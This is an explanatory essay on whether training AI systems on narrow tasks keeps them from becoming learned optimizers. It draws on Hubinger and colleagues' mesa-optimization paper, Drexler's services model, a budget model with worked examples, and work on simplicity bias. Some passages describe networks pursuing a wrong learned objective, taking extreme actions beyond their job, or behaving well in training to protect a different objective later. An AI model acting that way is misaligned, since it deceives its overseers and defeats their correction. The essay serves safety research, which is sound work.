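# Do narrow tasks keep trained AI systems from becoming optimizers?

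## What is a learned optimizer, and why might narrow tasks prevent one?

A learned optimizer is a trained neural network that, when it runs, compares candidate actions or plans and outputs those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. A trained network can instead use stored rules of thumb, without comparing alternatives. AI safety researchers care about the difference because a learned optimizer might competently pursue an objective its builders never intended. In 2019, some of them suggested that training each system on a narrow task could make learned optimizers less likely.

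Programmers train a network by choosing an objective, such as labeling images correctly or winning games, and running a procedure, usually gradient descent, that adjusts the network's weights in small steps that tend to improve its score. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes. Neither the programmers nor the procedure specifies how the trained network should get its results, so it could learn to get them by optimizing.

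*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of outputs, plans, strategies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights. It is the *base optimizer*, and the criterion it applies is the *base objective*. A network that gradient descent produces may also qualify, for instance if it predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. That network is then a *learned optimizer* (the paper's term is "mesa-optimizer"), and the criterion it uses to choose is its *learned objective*. Programmers specify the base objective, but the learned objective is whatever criterion happened to yield good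 scores in training.

This comparison of options inside the network is called *internal search*. The alternative is a *heuristic*, a stored rule that maps a kind of situation to a response. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, discussed how people combine the two in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A person who jumps at a loud noise is not weighing options, and comparing alternatives before every muscle movement would take far too much computation. But people clearly do search sometimes, and he suggested that one way to model them is as a bundle of heuristics that occasional careful planning revises. A network could presumably combine search and heuristics in any proportion.

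### Optimized without optimizing

A system can have the effects of an optimizer without being one. Suppose we say that a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were missing or did something random. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan gives a counterexample that he credits largely to Abram Demski. A bottle cap meets this definition because it keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, but the cap is just a rigid object. The optimizer is the human designer, who searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water.

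Requiring that an optimizer also be hard to describe in any simpler way would rule out bottle caps, but not Filan's example of his own liver. The liver is complicated, and his bank balance depends heavily on it, since without it he would be dead and earning no money. It would still be odd to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. Filan concludes that a good definition has to refer to the algorithm a system runs, and ideally would let someone inspect a program and decide whether it optimizes before running it.

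Hubinger and colleagues use the same bottle cap example and draw the same lesson from it. They say an image classifier has low error because training selected for low error, and that it generally performs no optimization of its own. Game-playing systems are harder to judge. OpenAI Five, a set of networks that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, looked as though it was trying to win. Hubinger guessed on AXRP that it was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" that gradient descent had selected for winning, with little search and no very coherent objective. When asked how often the networks of the time were learned optimizers, he said he had no idea, though he supposed that most were not.

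This definition is hard to apply because it depends on a system's internals. The 2019 paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists and that researchers' limited ability to read a network's workings would make any given case hard to settle. Filan wrote in a later review of his own post that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed a definition that avoids his counterexamples. Researchers still disagree about which networks should count as optimizers.

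### Tic-tac-toe and chess

Search helps little on some tasks. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly (complete a row if you can, otherwise block your opponent's, and so on), so a network that stores those rules would not play better by looking ahead. Hubinger and colleagues contrast tic-tac-toe with chess, Go and shogi. The best programs for those games in 2019 used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations of the game and spends more effort on the promising ones. Programmers wrote the search by hand, and a trained network estimated how good the moves and positions were.

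That arrangement is *external search*, and it does not show that training produces learned optimizers. The authors infer, more conjecturally, that if someone could train a plain network to play chess well with no search program attached, the network would "plausibly" have had to learn something like a tree search internally, at least under reasonable limits on computation. The paper gives no example of such a network, but it does explain why these games should differ from tic-tac-toe. Their positions are so varied that most are new to the player, and search can work out a response to a position that never appeared in training.

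Chess is among the paper's leading examples of a task that calls for search, even though it is one game with fixed rules and a clear result. By everyday standards, a system that only plays chess is about as narrow as systems get. So being a single task can't be all that makes tic-tac-toe safe from learned optimizers.

### Why a learned optimizer might be dangerous

Suppose a network learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in training are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so the training score can't distinguish a network that searches for doors from one that searches for red things. Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens when the doors are blue and the maze contains red objects. A network with the objective "reach something red" would reliably go to the wrong place. They call such a network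 *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that its learned objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not everywhere.

Hubinger used a variant on AXRP that makes the worry more precise. A network trains in small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and later faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may get lost, in which case neither its skill nor its objective has carried over. It may also navigate the larger maze without trouble and stop at the arrow. Getting lost is a familiar engineering failure. Stopping at the arrow is worse, because the network is still competent but has the wrong target, and better search makes it more effective at reaching that target. The 2019 paper raises two further dangers. A network might start optimizing when its programmers never meant it to, and take extreme actions far outside its intended job. A very capable one might also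 behave well during training because doing so protects a different objective later on.

The paper's one real-world illustration is evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced humans. Humans plan and choose in pursuit of food, company and many other things, and sometimes decide not to have children. The authors call this an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny.

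A network made only of heuristics might still be unsafe, though it seems less likely to fail in the purposeful way that the green arrow illustrates. Hubinger remarked on AXRP that when networks of the time met unfamiliar inputs, many of them just performed badly and did nothing very coherent. Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked him about a huge lookup table that lists, for every situation, the action a dangerous optimizer would have taken. Such a table performs no search but is exactly as dangerous. Hubinger answered that training would almost never find one, because it would have to store the results of complex optimization one by one, including results for situations outside the training data. That is a fair reply about the lookup table, but it does not cover ordinary heuristics that misfire while in charge of something important, and Hubinger granted that learned optimizers may not be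 the only kind of model to worry about. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, the ultimate concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Many services in place of one general system

The idea of dividing advanced AI into narrow pieces comes from Eric Drexler. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from how organizations develop AI, whereas much of the earlier writing pictured very capable AI as a single agent with goals of its own. Organizations do research and development to build products for particular tasks, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search, and Drexler calls these products *services*. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources,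 in bounded time. The collection of services becomes general because it includes the development of new services, so no single service has to be general.

Translation is the standard example. The system receives text, outputs it in another language, and the episode ends. A superb translator would need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but Drexler argues that if training rewards both quality and efficiency, the system will apply that knowledge only to translating. He compares this to vehicle design, where a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus can't set a speed record. Capabilities unrelated to the task use up resources, so strong optimization for the task removes them. For the argument to hold, the objective must have limits in space, time and scope, and training must penalize the system for the resources it uses and for its side effects. Drexler thinks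 services naturally meet these conditions.

This account still allows services to search. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed that many services, such as self-driving cars, are agents because they have to plan and make decisions. In his account, they are safe because their goals are bounded. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, his later look back at the report, still lists task-focused agents among the model's components. The report also warns that services working together could develop agent-like behavior that nobody designed, and it calls for further study of how to avoid this. Shah objected that the case for services leaves out the situation that worries safety researchers most, in which a system learns or plans after training has ended. For instance, a network with access to an external memory might carry out its own planning process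 while doing its job.

Under the heading "Task restriction", Hubinger and colleagues reason that if diverse environments make learned optimizers more probable, then keeping the tasks on which AI systems are trained highly restricted might make them less probable. They add that building many individual services instead of one general system "might be a way to accomplish this while still remaining competitive".

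The proposal is only two sentences long, and every step is hedged: diverse environments "seem" to raise the probability, the observation "suggests" a remedy, and the remedy "might" work. The paper doesn't test the proposal or estimate how large the effect would be. It offers theoretical considerations rather than concrete examples because its authors expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The paragraph just before the proposal also gives a reason for doubt, which is that a strong enough preference for short programs could favor search even when training contains only one maze. The paper does not show that narrow AI is safe from learned optimizers, so citing it for that claim is a mistake.

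Drexler restricts what a service delivers, while Hubinger and colleagues restrict what a system trains on. The translator meets Drexler's restriction even though it trains on what he describes as "indefinitely large and broad text corpora". Elsewhere in his report, he defends open-ended, human-like learning as a way to develop skills for bounded tasks. A service can therefore be narrow in Drexler's sense and still have the kind of varied training that, according to Hubinger and colleagues, makes learned optimizers more likely.

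### Three separate claims

The hope that narrow services will protect against learned optimizers depends on three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

*Narrow training favors heuristics.* This is a claim about what gradient descent finds. Researchers can test it, at least in small cases, by varying how many mazes or puzzles a network trains on and then examining the trained network. Chess suggests that the answer will depend on what "narrow" means.

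*Heuristics are safer than search.* Experiments on the first point would not settle this claim. It could be false if rule-bound systems cause serious harm on inputs that their rules do not fit, or if a system can pursue a coherent bad objective without doing anything that counts as search.

*A useful service can stay narrow.* The objections to this claim concern performance and cost. Shah doubted it in 2019. He had concluded from computer vision and language processing that a single system trained end to end outperforms one built from separate parts, and he expected a general agent, once someone could build one, to outperform a collection of services at most tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years after the report, faults it for neglecting foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses.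 The critique interprets Drexler as implying that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though it allows that he may not have meant this. Drexler's remarks on translation suggest that he did not. But a developer who builds a translation service by adapting a foundation model starts with a network that has already been trained broadly, and restricting the service to translation does not undo that training.

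## Why would varied situations favor search at run time?

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect learned optimizers in varied environments. The first is that a search procedure can be a shorter program than the behavior it produces. The second is that tuning heuristics in advance divides the training effort among all the situations the network will meet, whereas a network that searches at run time only has to find good behavior for the situation it is in. This makes search look better as the number of situations grows. They turn the second reason into a small mathematical model.

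### Counting optimization in bits

The model measures work by how many times an optimizer halves the space of options. Suppose there are 1,024 possible policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do. Ten halvings leave one policy, so singling it out takes 10 bits of optimization. The measure comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008). If a fraction $p$ of all possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimizer has applied $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is about 20 bits when $p$ is one in a million.

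Yudkowsky also gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which fits the 2019 argument well. Its programmers had to do the work of writing the program only once, but the program has to optimize its moves separately in every game.

Bits are hard to count in a real network. When Hubinger and colleagues also posted their argument online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader asked how many times gradient descent halves its search space. Another suggested measuring the share of all possible weight settings that score at least as well as the trained network, but admitted that a continuous space of weights doesn't really have a size from which to calculate a share. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure leaves out how many attempts the optimizer needed. The model is therefore useful for thinking about a trade-off, but an engineer could not measure its quantities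 from a training run.

### The budget

Suppose training can apply $P$ bits in total, where the paper takes $P$ to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Suppose also that the environment contains $N$ instances, and each needs a completely different policy. If training uses all $P$ bits on heuristics, each instance gets $P/N$ bits.

Training can instead spend part of the budget on making the network search. Let $x$ be the number of bits the network applies at run time, and let $f(x)$ be the number of training bits it takes to produce a network that can do this. That leaves $P-f(x)$ for heuristics, split $N$ ways. The run-time bits are not split, because the network searches afresh in each instance. The total for each instance is

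$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

The model assumes that training selects the $x$ that maximizes this total, subject to $f(x) \leq P$. The paper frames this as maximizing the minimum level of performance, and a footnote adds that the argument also works for average performance.

If $f$ is smooth and convex, so that each further bit of search costs at least as much as the last, calculus gives the best $x$. A little more search raises the second term at a rate of 1 and lowers the first at a rate of $f'(x)/N$. The two balance where

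$$f'(x)=N,$$

unless the training budget or the network's computation runs out sooner. A larger $N$ therefore calls for more search. If $f(x)=x^2$, for instance, the best $x$ is $N/2$, which is 5 bits for 10 instances and 20 bits for 40. With a cost like that, narrow training reduces search but never eliminates it.

If search takes too much training to get started, the system won't search at all. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that much of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Compared with heuristics alone, search adds $x$ bits to each instance and takes away $f(x)/N$, so it does better when $N$ is greater than $f(x)/x$, the average amount of training needed for one bit of search.

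$P$ drops out of this comparison because more training helps both options equally. It matters only because $P$ must be at least $f(x)$. So in this model, training longer on the same narrow task never makes search less favorable, and it might raise $P$ enough to make search possible.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let $f(0)=0$ when the network doesn't search, and let $f(x)=1000+10x$ for any $x$ above 0. Building any search then takes 1,000 bits, plus 10 more for each bit of search. The network has enough computation for at most 50 bits of search, and $P$ is 3,000.

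| Instances ($N$) | Bits per instance, heuristics alone | Bits per instance, with 50 bits of search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 150 + 50 = 200 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| 100 | 30 | 15 + 50 = 65 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.5 + 50 = 51.5 |

The best amount of search changes abruptly at the break-even point of 30 instances. Below that, it is best for training to build no search, and above it, as much as the network can run, because once the startup requirement is met, each extra bit of search takes less than one bit of heuristics away from each instance. As $N$ grows without limit, the total approaches 50, the contribution of search alone. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one of its authors explained that they meant only this limit when they wrote that $x$ comes to "dominate".

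The example also assumes that more bits always help. If 30 bits are enough for perfect performance, heuristics already suffice at 100 instances and search can't improve on them, as in tic-tac-toe.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a similar crossover in its theory of how networks move from memorizing to generalizing. Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, until at some critical size it is about as efficient as generalizing. But a generalizing solution doesn't have to search, so this crossover is not evidence that varied situations favor search at run time.

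### Instances with answers in common

Real situations rarely need completely distinct policies. Suppose the 100 instances fall into 10 groups, and one policy works for every member of a group. Training then has to tune only 10 sets of heuristics, so each set gets 300 bits, and search performs worse than the heuristics. The effective $N$ is the number of distinct policies the environment requires. *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges that it is unclear how finely to divide an environment when counting them.

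A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made this point using language models. The commenter thought that adding tasks made broad initial training more worthwhile, the opposite of what the model predicts, and pointed out that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. This is a good objection to counting every task as a separate instance. It doesn't show that GPT-2 is a collection of heuristics, because "predicts text" describes what the network does, not how it does it.

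Search also requires the situations to share some structure. A chess program can use the same search procedure in every position because the rules never change. If they changed from one position to the next, the program would need a new model of the game each time. Search should therefore have the greatest advantage when the rules stay the same but the solutions differ, as in mazes and chess.

### Search needs knowledge of its domain

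In the model, $f(x)$ does not depend on $N$. The justification, given in a footnote, is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter on the original post replied that this sounded "blatantly false" for anything except an idealized, fully general optimizer.

The commenter gave examples from computer science. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is hard in general, but easy if each condition involves only two variables. Finding the longest path through a network of points is also hard in general, but easy if the links run one way and never form a loop. A program can use these shortcuts only if it contains them. Likewise, a search procedure has to include whatever the system has already learned about a domain in training, or the search will repeat that work.

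A co-author accepted that the cost would vary between environments, but suspected that the amount of optimization needed would vary much more. The footnote now claims only that the cost is "relatively independent" of the environment. The commenter had a strong intuition the other way, and the exchange ended without agreement.

The model's result can change if search requires $c$ bits of stored knowledge specific to each instance. Then $f(x)$ grows by $cN$, and dividing by $N$ leaves a loss of $c$ bits per instance, however many instances there are. If $c$ is at least as large as $x$, search is never the better option. For chess positions, $c$ is close to zero because the same rules cover them all. For a system that has to play chess, translate and drive a car, $c$ could be large. So the model makes a better case for search on one task with many instances than on many unrelated tasks. This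 is a problem for the proposal to build narrow services, since a service with a single task may still handle millions of instances.

Some evidence suggests that the best search method depends on the domain. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) compared four external search methods on twelve tasks that involved improving a computer program's performance. Each method could evaluate 500 candidates. The methods did about equally well on the easy tasks, but their results differed on the hard ones, and none was the most efficient on every task. Researchers specified these methods in advance, so the experiment does not measure how much training a network would need to learn one.

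Another comment on the 2019 post listed what a search has to get right to generalize: the available options, their consequences, and how good those consequences are. AlphaZero, which played chess, Go and shogi with external search, had the exact rules of each game and so could predict consequences perfectly. A network that had to learn to predict consequences would use up part of its training doing so, and the accuracy of its predictions would limit the quality of its search.

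### Limits on computation at run time

The paper notes that $x$ has a maximum, because a network can do only so much computation when it runs. Lowering that maximum can reverse the model's result. If the network in the example could do only 5 bits of search, getting them would take 1,050 training bits, and the break-even point would rise from 30 instances to 210.

Gaining bits at run time can take a great deal of computation. The simplest kind of search samples $n$ candidates and keeps the best. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the formula $\log(n)-(n-1)/n$ for how far this selection shifts a model's outputs, and finds it accurate when $n$ is small compared with the number of possible outputs. Converted to bits, the formula implies about 2,800 candidates for 10 bits, 2.9 million for 20, and roughly 3 quadrillion for the 50 in the example. No network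 could blindly sample that many, so it would need a way to tell which candidates to skip, which again takes knowledge of the domain.

Search also competes with heuristics for computation, which the model leaves out. *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, a forum post from 2022, argues that a network trained by gradient descent performs a fixed amount of computation, so any computation used to compare candidates could have gone toward running a better policy. The post makes an exception for domains such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities for a shortcut to exploit. An unfinished forum post, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, adds that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses each weight only once per pass. Training would have to build each round of a search separately, so $f(x)$ might rise steeply. Hubinger and colleagues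 likewise expected search to be easier to learn in networks that can reuse computations or store intermediate results.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) suggested that most networks would be heuristic because developers spent vastly more computation on training a model than on running it. Developers now have a reason to spend more at run time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes systems that draw multiple samples, deliberate for longer or search over partial solutions to answer a single query. It raises the question of how to divide a fixed budget between training and this extra work. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that, in the board game Hex, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much search at run time. The search ran outside the network, so the result supports the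 2019 paper's assumption that training and run-time computation can replace each other, but it isn't evidence that training builds search into a network.

### What gradient descent can find

Even if search would perform best overall, training may fail to find it. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs a path along which performance improves almost continuously. Hubinger and colleagues call this *reachability*. A half-built search procedure might be useless, and then nothing would guide training toward the finished one.

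*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to search graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. With the network fixed at eight layers, the chance that it learned the task to 99.5% accuracy became vanishingly small as the maximum graph size increased. There are far more possible large graphs than small ones, so by the budget argument training should have favored search more strongly, but search evidently also became harder to learn. The result may not carry over to large networks.

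*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that a graph's structure also affects whether transformers can learn which of its points connect to which. It cites theoretical work suggesting that the number of layers required grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. Both results are hard to reconcile with a single cost function $f(x)$ for every domain.

### Plants and animals

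The paper illustrates its model with biology. Evolution has to spread its optimization over a huge range of situations, so the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, have to be simple. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimization themselves, using information from their surroundings, and their behavior can be much more complex. Humans can find good policies even in environments new to them.

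The paper offers this only as an analogy and notes one important difference. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain indirectly, and this bottleneck favors compact designs, whereas gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points to another difference. The animals in a single generation collectively take billions of learning steps, and nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. Evolution therefore strongly favored brains that work things out for themselves. A network in training keeps what it learns in its weights, so it has less need to work out the same things again at run time.

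*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) tested part of the biological story in simulation. A prey animal had to cross a grid to safety while a predator chased it. It either planned by simulating up to 5,000 future states or followed habits, which were whole routes that had worked before. Habits did about as well as planning in open spaces and in very cluttered ones, where successful routes looked much alike. Planning was clearly better at intermediate levels of clutter, in patchy landscapes resembling a savanna, where the best route depended on what the predator did.

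Planning helped when the right action depended on how events unfolded, and adding more obstacles did not always increase its advantage. But the comparison put habit at a disadvantage, because prey acting from habit followed their chosen route to the end, even if the predator moved into their path. Prey using simple reactive rules, such as keeping an obstacle between themselves and the predator, might have closed some of the gap without planning.

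## Does a preference for short programs favor search even on a single task?

In the budget model, search helps on a single instance only if each bit of it uses less than one bit of training, which seems unlikely when training has to build the search procedure from scratch. Hubinger and colleagues' other argument for learned optimizers is based on compression and doesn't require many instances. They expect base optimizers to generally prefer less complex networks, so when good performance requires a complicated policy, training should favor a compressed version of it. A search procedure can be that compressed version, because the network stores a way of working out what to do instead of the answers.

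Complexity here means description length, the number of bits it takes to write a program down. A network that learns to classify random noise has no pattern to exploit, so no program for the task is much shorter than a list of the answers. A chess program can be much shorter than a list of moves for every position, because the same tree search works in all of them.

### One long maze

In the paper's example, a network receives a maze and has to output a path from start to finish. The paper gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the right path passes $T$ junctions, each with two ways to continue. One bit records each choice, so the whole path takes about $T$ bits. Suppose also that a general maze solver takes $S = 2{,}000$ bits.

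For a maze with 200 junctions, the path takes 200 bits, and the solver is ten times longer. For a maze with 5,000 junctions, the solver is less than half as long as the path. A preference for short programs would then favor the solver even though training contains only one maze. If training contains $M$ mazes of equal length, storing all their paths takes $M$ times $T$ bits, and the solver is shorter when

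$$MT>S.$$

Eleven mazes with 200 junctions each are enough for a preference for short programs to favor search. Whether it does so depends on the total amount of unpredictable behavior the task requires, and one long maze can require as much as many short ones. Restricting a system to a single maze helps avoid search only if the maze is also simple. Training on the same maze more often makes no difference, because a network that has stored the path can reuse it every time.

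The calculation makes some assumptions that favor search. A path with a regular pattern, such as turning left every time, takes far fewer than $T$ bits to store. The solver also needs the maze's layout as input. If the network had to store the layout, that would usually take more bits than storing the path, and search would save no bits. And a short solver doesn't have to search, since keeping one hand on the wall leads out of many mazes without comparing routes.

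Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make a similar comparison for ordinary supervised learning. Their idealized learner picks the model $p$ with the smallest total

$$L(p)+N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits that describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that it takes to correct the model's predictions. A crude model is cheap to describe but needs corrections on every example. A better model costs more once and less afterward, so it wins when there is enough data. The maze solver fits this pattern, with a single cost of $S$ in place of $T$ bits for every new maze.

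They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether each digit was small or large, and could use the digit's shape, a color that often matched the answer, or watermarks it would have to memorize. As the training set grew, the networks changed which features they relied on, as the theory predicts an optimal compressor would. This supports the general theory, but none of the features required search.

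### Small weights and short programs

Hubinger and colleagues describe several sources of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to favor simple solutions. Programmers can impose it by penalizing large weights or by making different parts of a network share weights. A network's design can also make simple functions easier to fit without any penalty. A small network has to compress its solution because it has no room for a long list of special cases. A larger network has less need to compress, and so less need for search, but it can represent more algorithms, which makes search easier to express.

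Some evidence supports the bias that comes from design. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who estimated how likely a network with randomly sampled weights is to compute a given function. The probability roughly follows $2^{-\tilde{K}}$, where $\tilde{K}$ measures the function's complexity. By that formula, a function that is 10 bits more complex is about a thousand times less likely.

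However, Mingard and colleagues based $\tilde{K}$ on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens data by exploiting repetition. A list of paths through unrelated mazes contains little repetition, so Lempel-Ziv would rate it as complex even if a 2,000-bit solver could generate all of it. Their result therefore doesn't show that networks prefer functions with short *search* programs. *Solomonoff induction* also raises the more general objection that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some simplicity bias. Saying that networks prefer simple functions is not very informative without saying which measure of simplicity they follow.

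Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, argued that the compression argument relies on the wrong measure, something like *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. In his view, gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, finds networks with a low weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size. He saw no reason to think that small weights amount to a short program. When a commenter on a related post said he had some mathematics hinting that the two measures were roughly equivalent, Vendrov replied that this could change his mind.

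Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a version of that equivalence. If $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the smallest weight norm of any network that computes it, in suitable units, approaches

$$\frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

as $K$ grows. The proof assumes that every weight is a multiple of some smallest step. Each nonzero weight then adds at least a fixed amount to the norm, so a network with a small norm has few nonzero weights. A program can reproduce that network by listing where those weights are and what they are, which takes roughly $n\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ weights. In the other direction, Musat shows how to encode any program in the positions of about that many weights. By this formula, a function whose shortest program has a million bits needs roughly 50,000 nonzero weights.

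This weakens Vendrov's objection, but the theorem covers only *looped* networks, which apply the same weights as many times as the computation requires. A written program that repeats a step 50 times to solve a maze contains that step once, inside a loop. An ordinary transformer has no such loop, so it may need 50 copies of the step in its weights, and weight decay penalizes every copy. In ordinary networks, then, a repetitive procedure, as search tends to be, can have a short description but a large weight norm.

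The theorem also concerns the smallest-norm network that exists, which gradient descent may not find. Musat also considered the whole range of networks that fit the data, and a match with the preference for short programs appeared unlikely under common assumptions about how their weights are distributed. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a gap between the theory and the description-length objectives used in practice. It proves that better objectives for transformers exist, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary training already minimizes description length.

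John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), gives an argument for simplicity that doesn't involve weight decay. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, he argues that a policy that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce that policy and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov replied to a similar argument with a counterexample. Suppose the network is a single square grid of numbers that transforms its input. Almost every random grid performs a transformation with no description shorter than the grid itself. Simpler transformations are so rare that the pressure toward them is negligible.

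He also asked why, if so many weights were free, nobody could shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In 2022 he estimated that performance dropped sharply once a model was shrunk by more than a factor of about two. The commenter who had given the mathematical argument answered that having half of all directions free would already be a lot, and that a free direction may involve many weights at once, in which case nobody can remove it simply by deleting individual weights. The geometry seems right to me, but it doesn't show how strong the preference for short programs is.

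### Reaching the solver in small steps

Arguments about the shortest program apply best to a learner that can examine every program and keep the simplest one that works. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) contrasts such a learner with gradient descent, which settles into one local minimum and can't explore others. Even if the shortest program for a maze is a solver, gradient descent can reach it only through small improvements.

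On a single maze, this condition seems to favor memorizing. If the training score gives credit for partial paths, each correct turn helps, so gradient descent can learn the path one junction at a time, while half a solver may be useless. Once the network has stored the whole path, its score is perfect, and only the preference for simplicity still pushes it toward a solver. To get there, training would have to pass through a series of intermediate networks that all perform about as well as the stored path.

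Weight decay can sometimes cause a change like this. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and much later learns a solution that generalizes, without seeing any new examples. But a standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, which takes no search, and the networks in those experiments train on many different sums. Grokking therefore shows that training can move a network from memorizing to a general solution, but it doesn't show that training on a single maze could produce a maze solver.

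Direct attempts to teach models to search have had trouble even with plenty of variety in the training data, as in the graph experiments of *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related difficulty with models that learn to write out their reasoning. On problems where nothing indicates which option to try next, the model had no sequence of steps to imitate that led forward to the answer. The winning entry in a competition on these problems got around this with a catalog of candidates that programmers had computed in advance. The model memorized the catalog, recalled the relevant candidates and checked them. Checking candidates is a limited form of comparison, but the programmers had already done the computationally demanding part of the search.

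### Charging for time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably close to the shortest sorting program, but it is uselessly slow. He suspects that people expect search partly because human programmers usually have computer time to spare and value short code, which is easy to write and understand.

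Hubinger and colleagues agree that a penalty on running time should work against learned optimizers, because it rewards a network for having its heuristics ready in advance. The maze example can include such a penalty. Suppose each step of computation costs as much as $\lambda$ bits of description. Following a stored path takes one step per junction, while the solver explores dead ends and takes $k$ steps per junction. On a single maze, the solver has the lower total cost when

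$$T\,[1-\lambda(k-1)]>S.$$

With $k=5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the maze needs more than about 3,300 junctions before the solver wins, up from 2,000. With $\lambda=0.25$, the left side is zero, and the solver never wins, however long the maze is. With $M$ mazes the condition becomes

$$MT>S+\lambda(k-1)T,$$

if finding the right stored path takes negligible time. For mazes of 200 junctions, even the larger penalty raises the threshold only from 10 mazes to 11. Storage grows with every new maze, but the time it takes to solve any one of them doesn't. A strong preference for speed can therefore rule out search on one maze while hardly affecting it on many, which makes narrow training protective again.

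Real networks usually face a limit on total computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps in Vendrov's illustration, rather than a penalty for each step. The objection that search takes computation away from a better policy is good when performance can still improve. On a single maze, though, a stored path is already perfect, so using the spare computation for search doesn't reduce performance.

The limit still matters for long mazes, where search saves the most storage. A solver that visits junctions one after another can't get through 2,000 of them in 50 steps, though one that explores many passages at once might. A network with a memory can run for more steps. Language models that write out intermediate reasoning have such a memory, and Musat cites proofs that this memory lets transformers carry out any computation, given enough steps.

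### The smallest circuit

The 2019 paper extends its point about speed to a "speculative conjecture" that neither the Boolean circuit with the fewest gates nor the one with the shortest chain of gates can be a learned optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates with no loops, so repeating a step takes another copy of the gates. Its size therefore reflects both how much work it does and how long its description is. The intuition is that if a circuit searches for an answer, a smaller one could skip the search and go straight to the result.

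Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues against relying on this. He asks whether the smallest circuit for a task could appear to work well and then fail in a harmful way. He considers tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data", where each problem comes with its own examples to learn from. A lookup table might be the smallest solution for a few such problems, but it grows with each one while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough problems the smallest circuit should contain a learning algorithm. That algorithm searches for a model to solve each problem, and the model it finds isn't guaranteed to be small or safe.

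The formal part of the post combines all the problems into one large task. If the smallest circuit for the collection behaves deceptively on one problem, the smallest circuit for the combined task does too. The proof doesn't establish that such a collection exists, and one commenter pointed out that it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches.

Another commenter doubted that the fastest solution would learn anything. Where events are predictable, a table needs to store only the best sequence of actions, not a response to every possible situation. With several tasks, a program could identify the task and run the best policy for it. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. With enough such functions, he thought, a table would need too many resources and something like gradient descent would be hard to beat. The commenter accepted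 that a table would fail on an infinite set of inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics.

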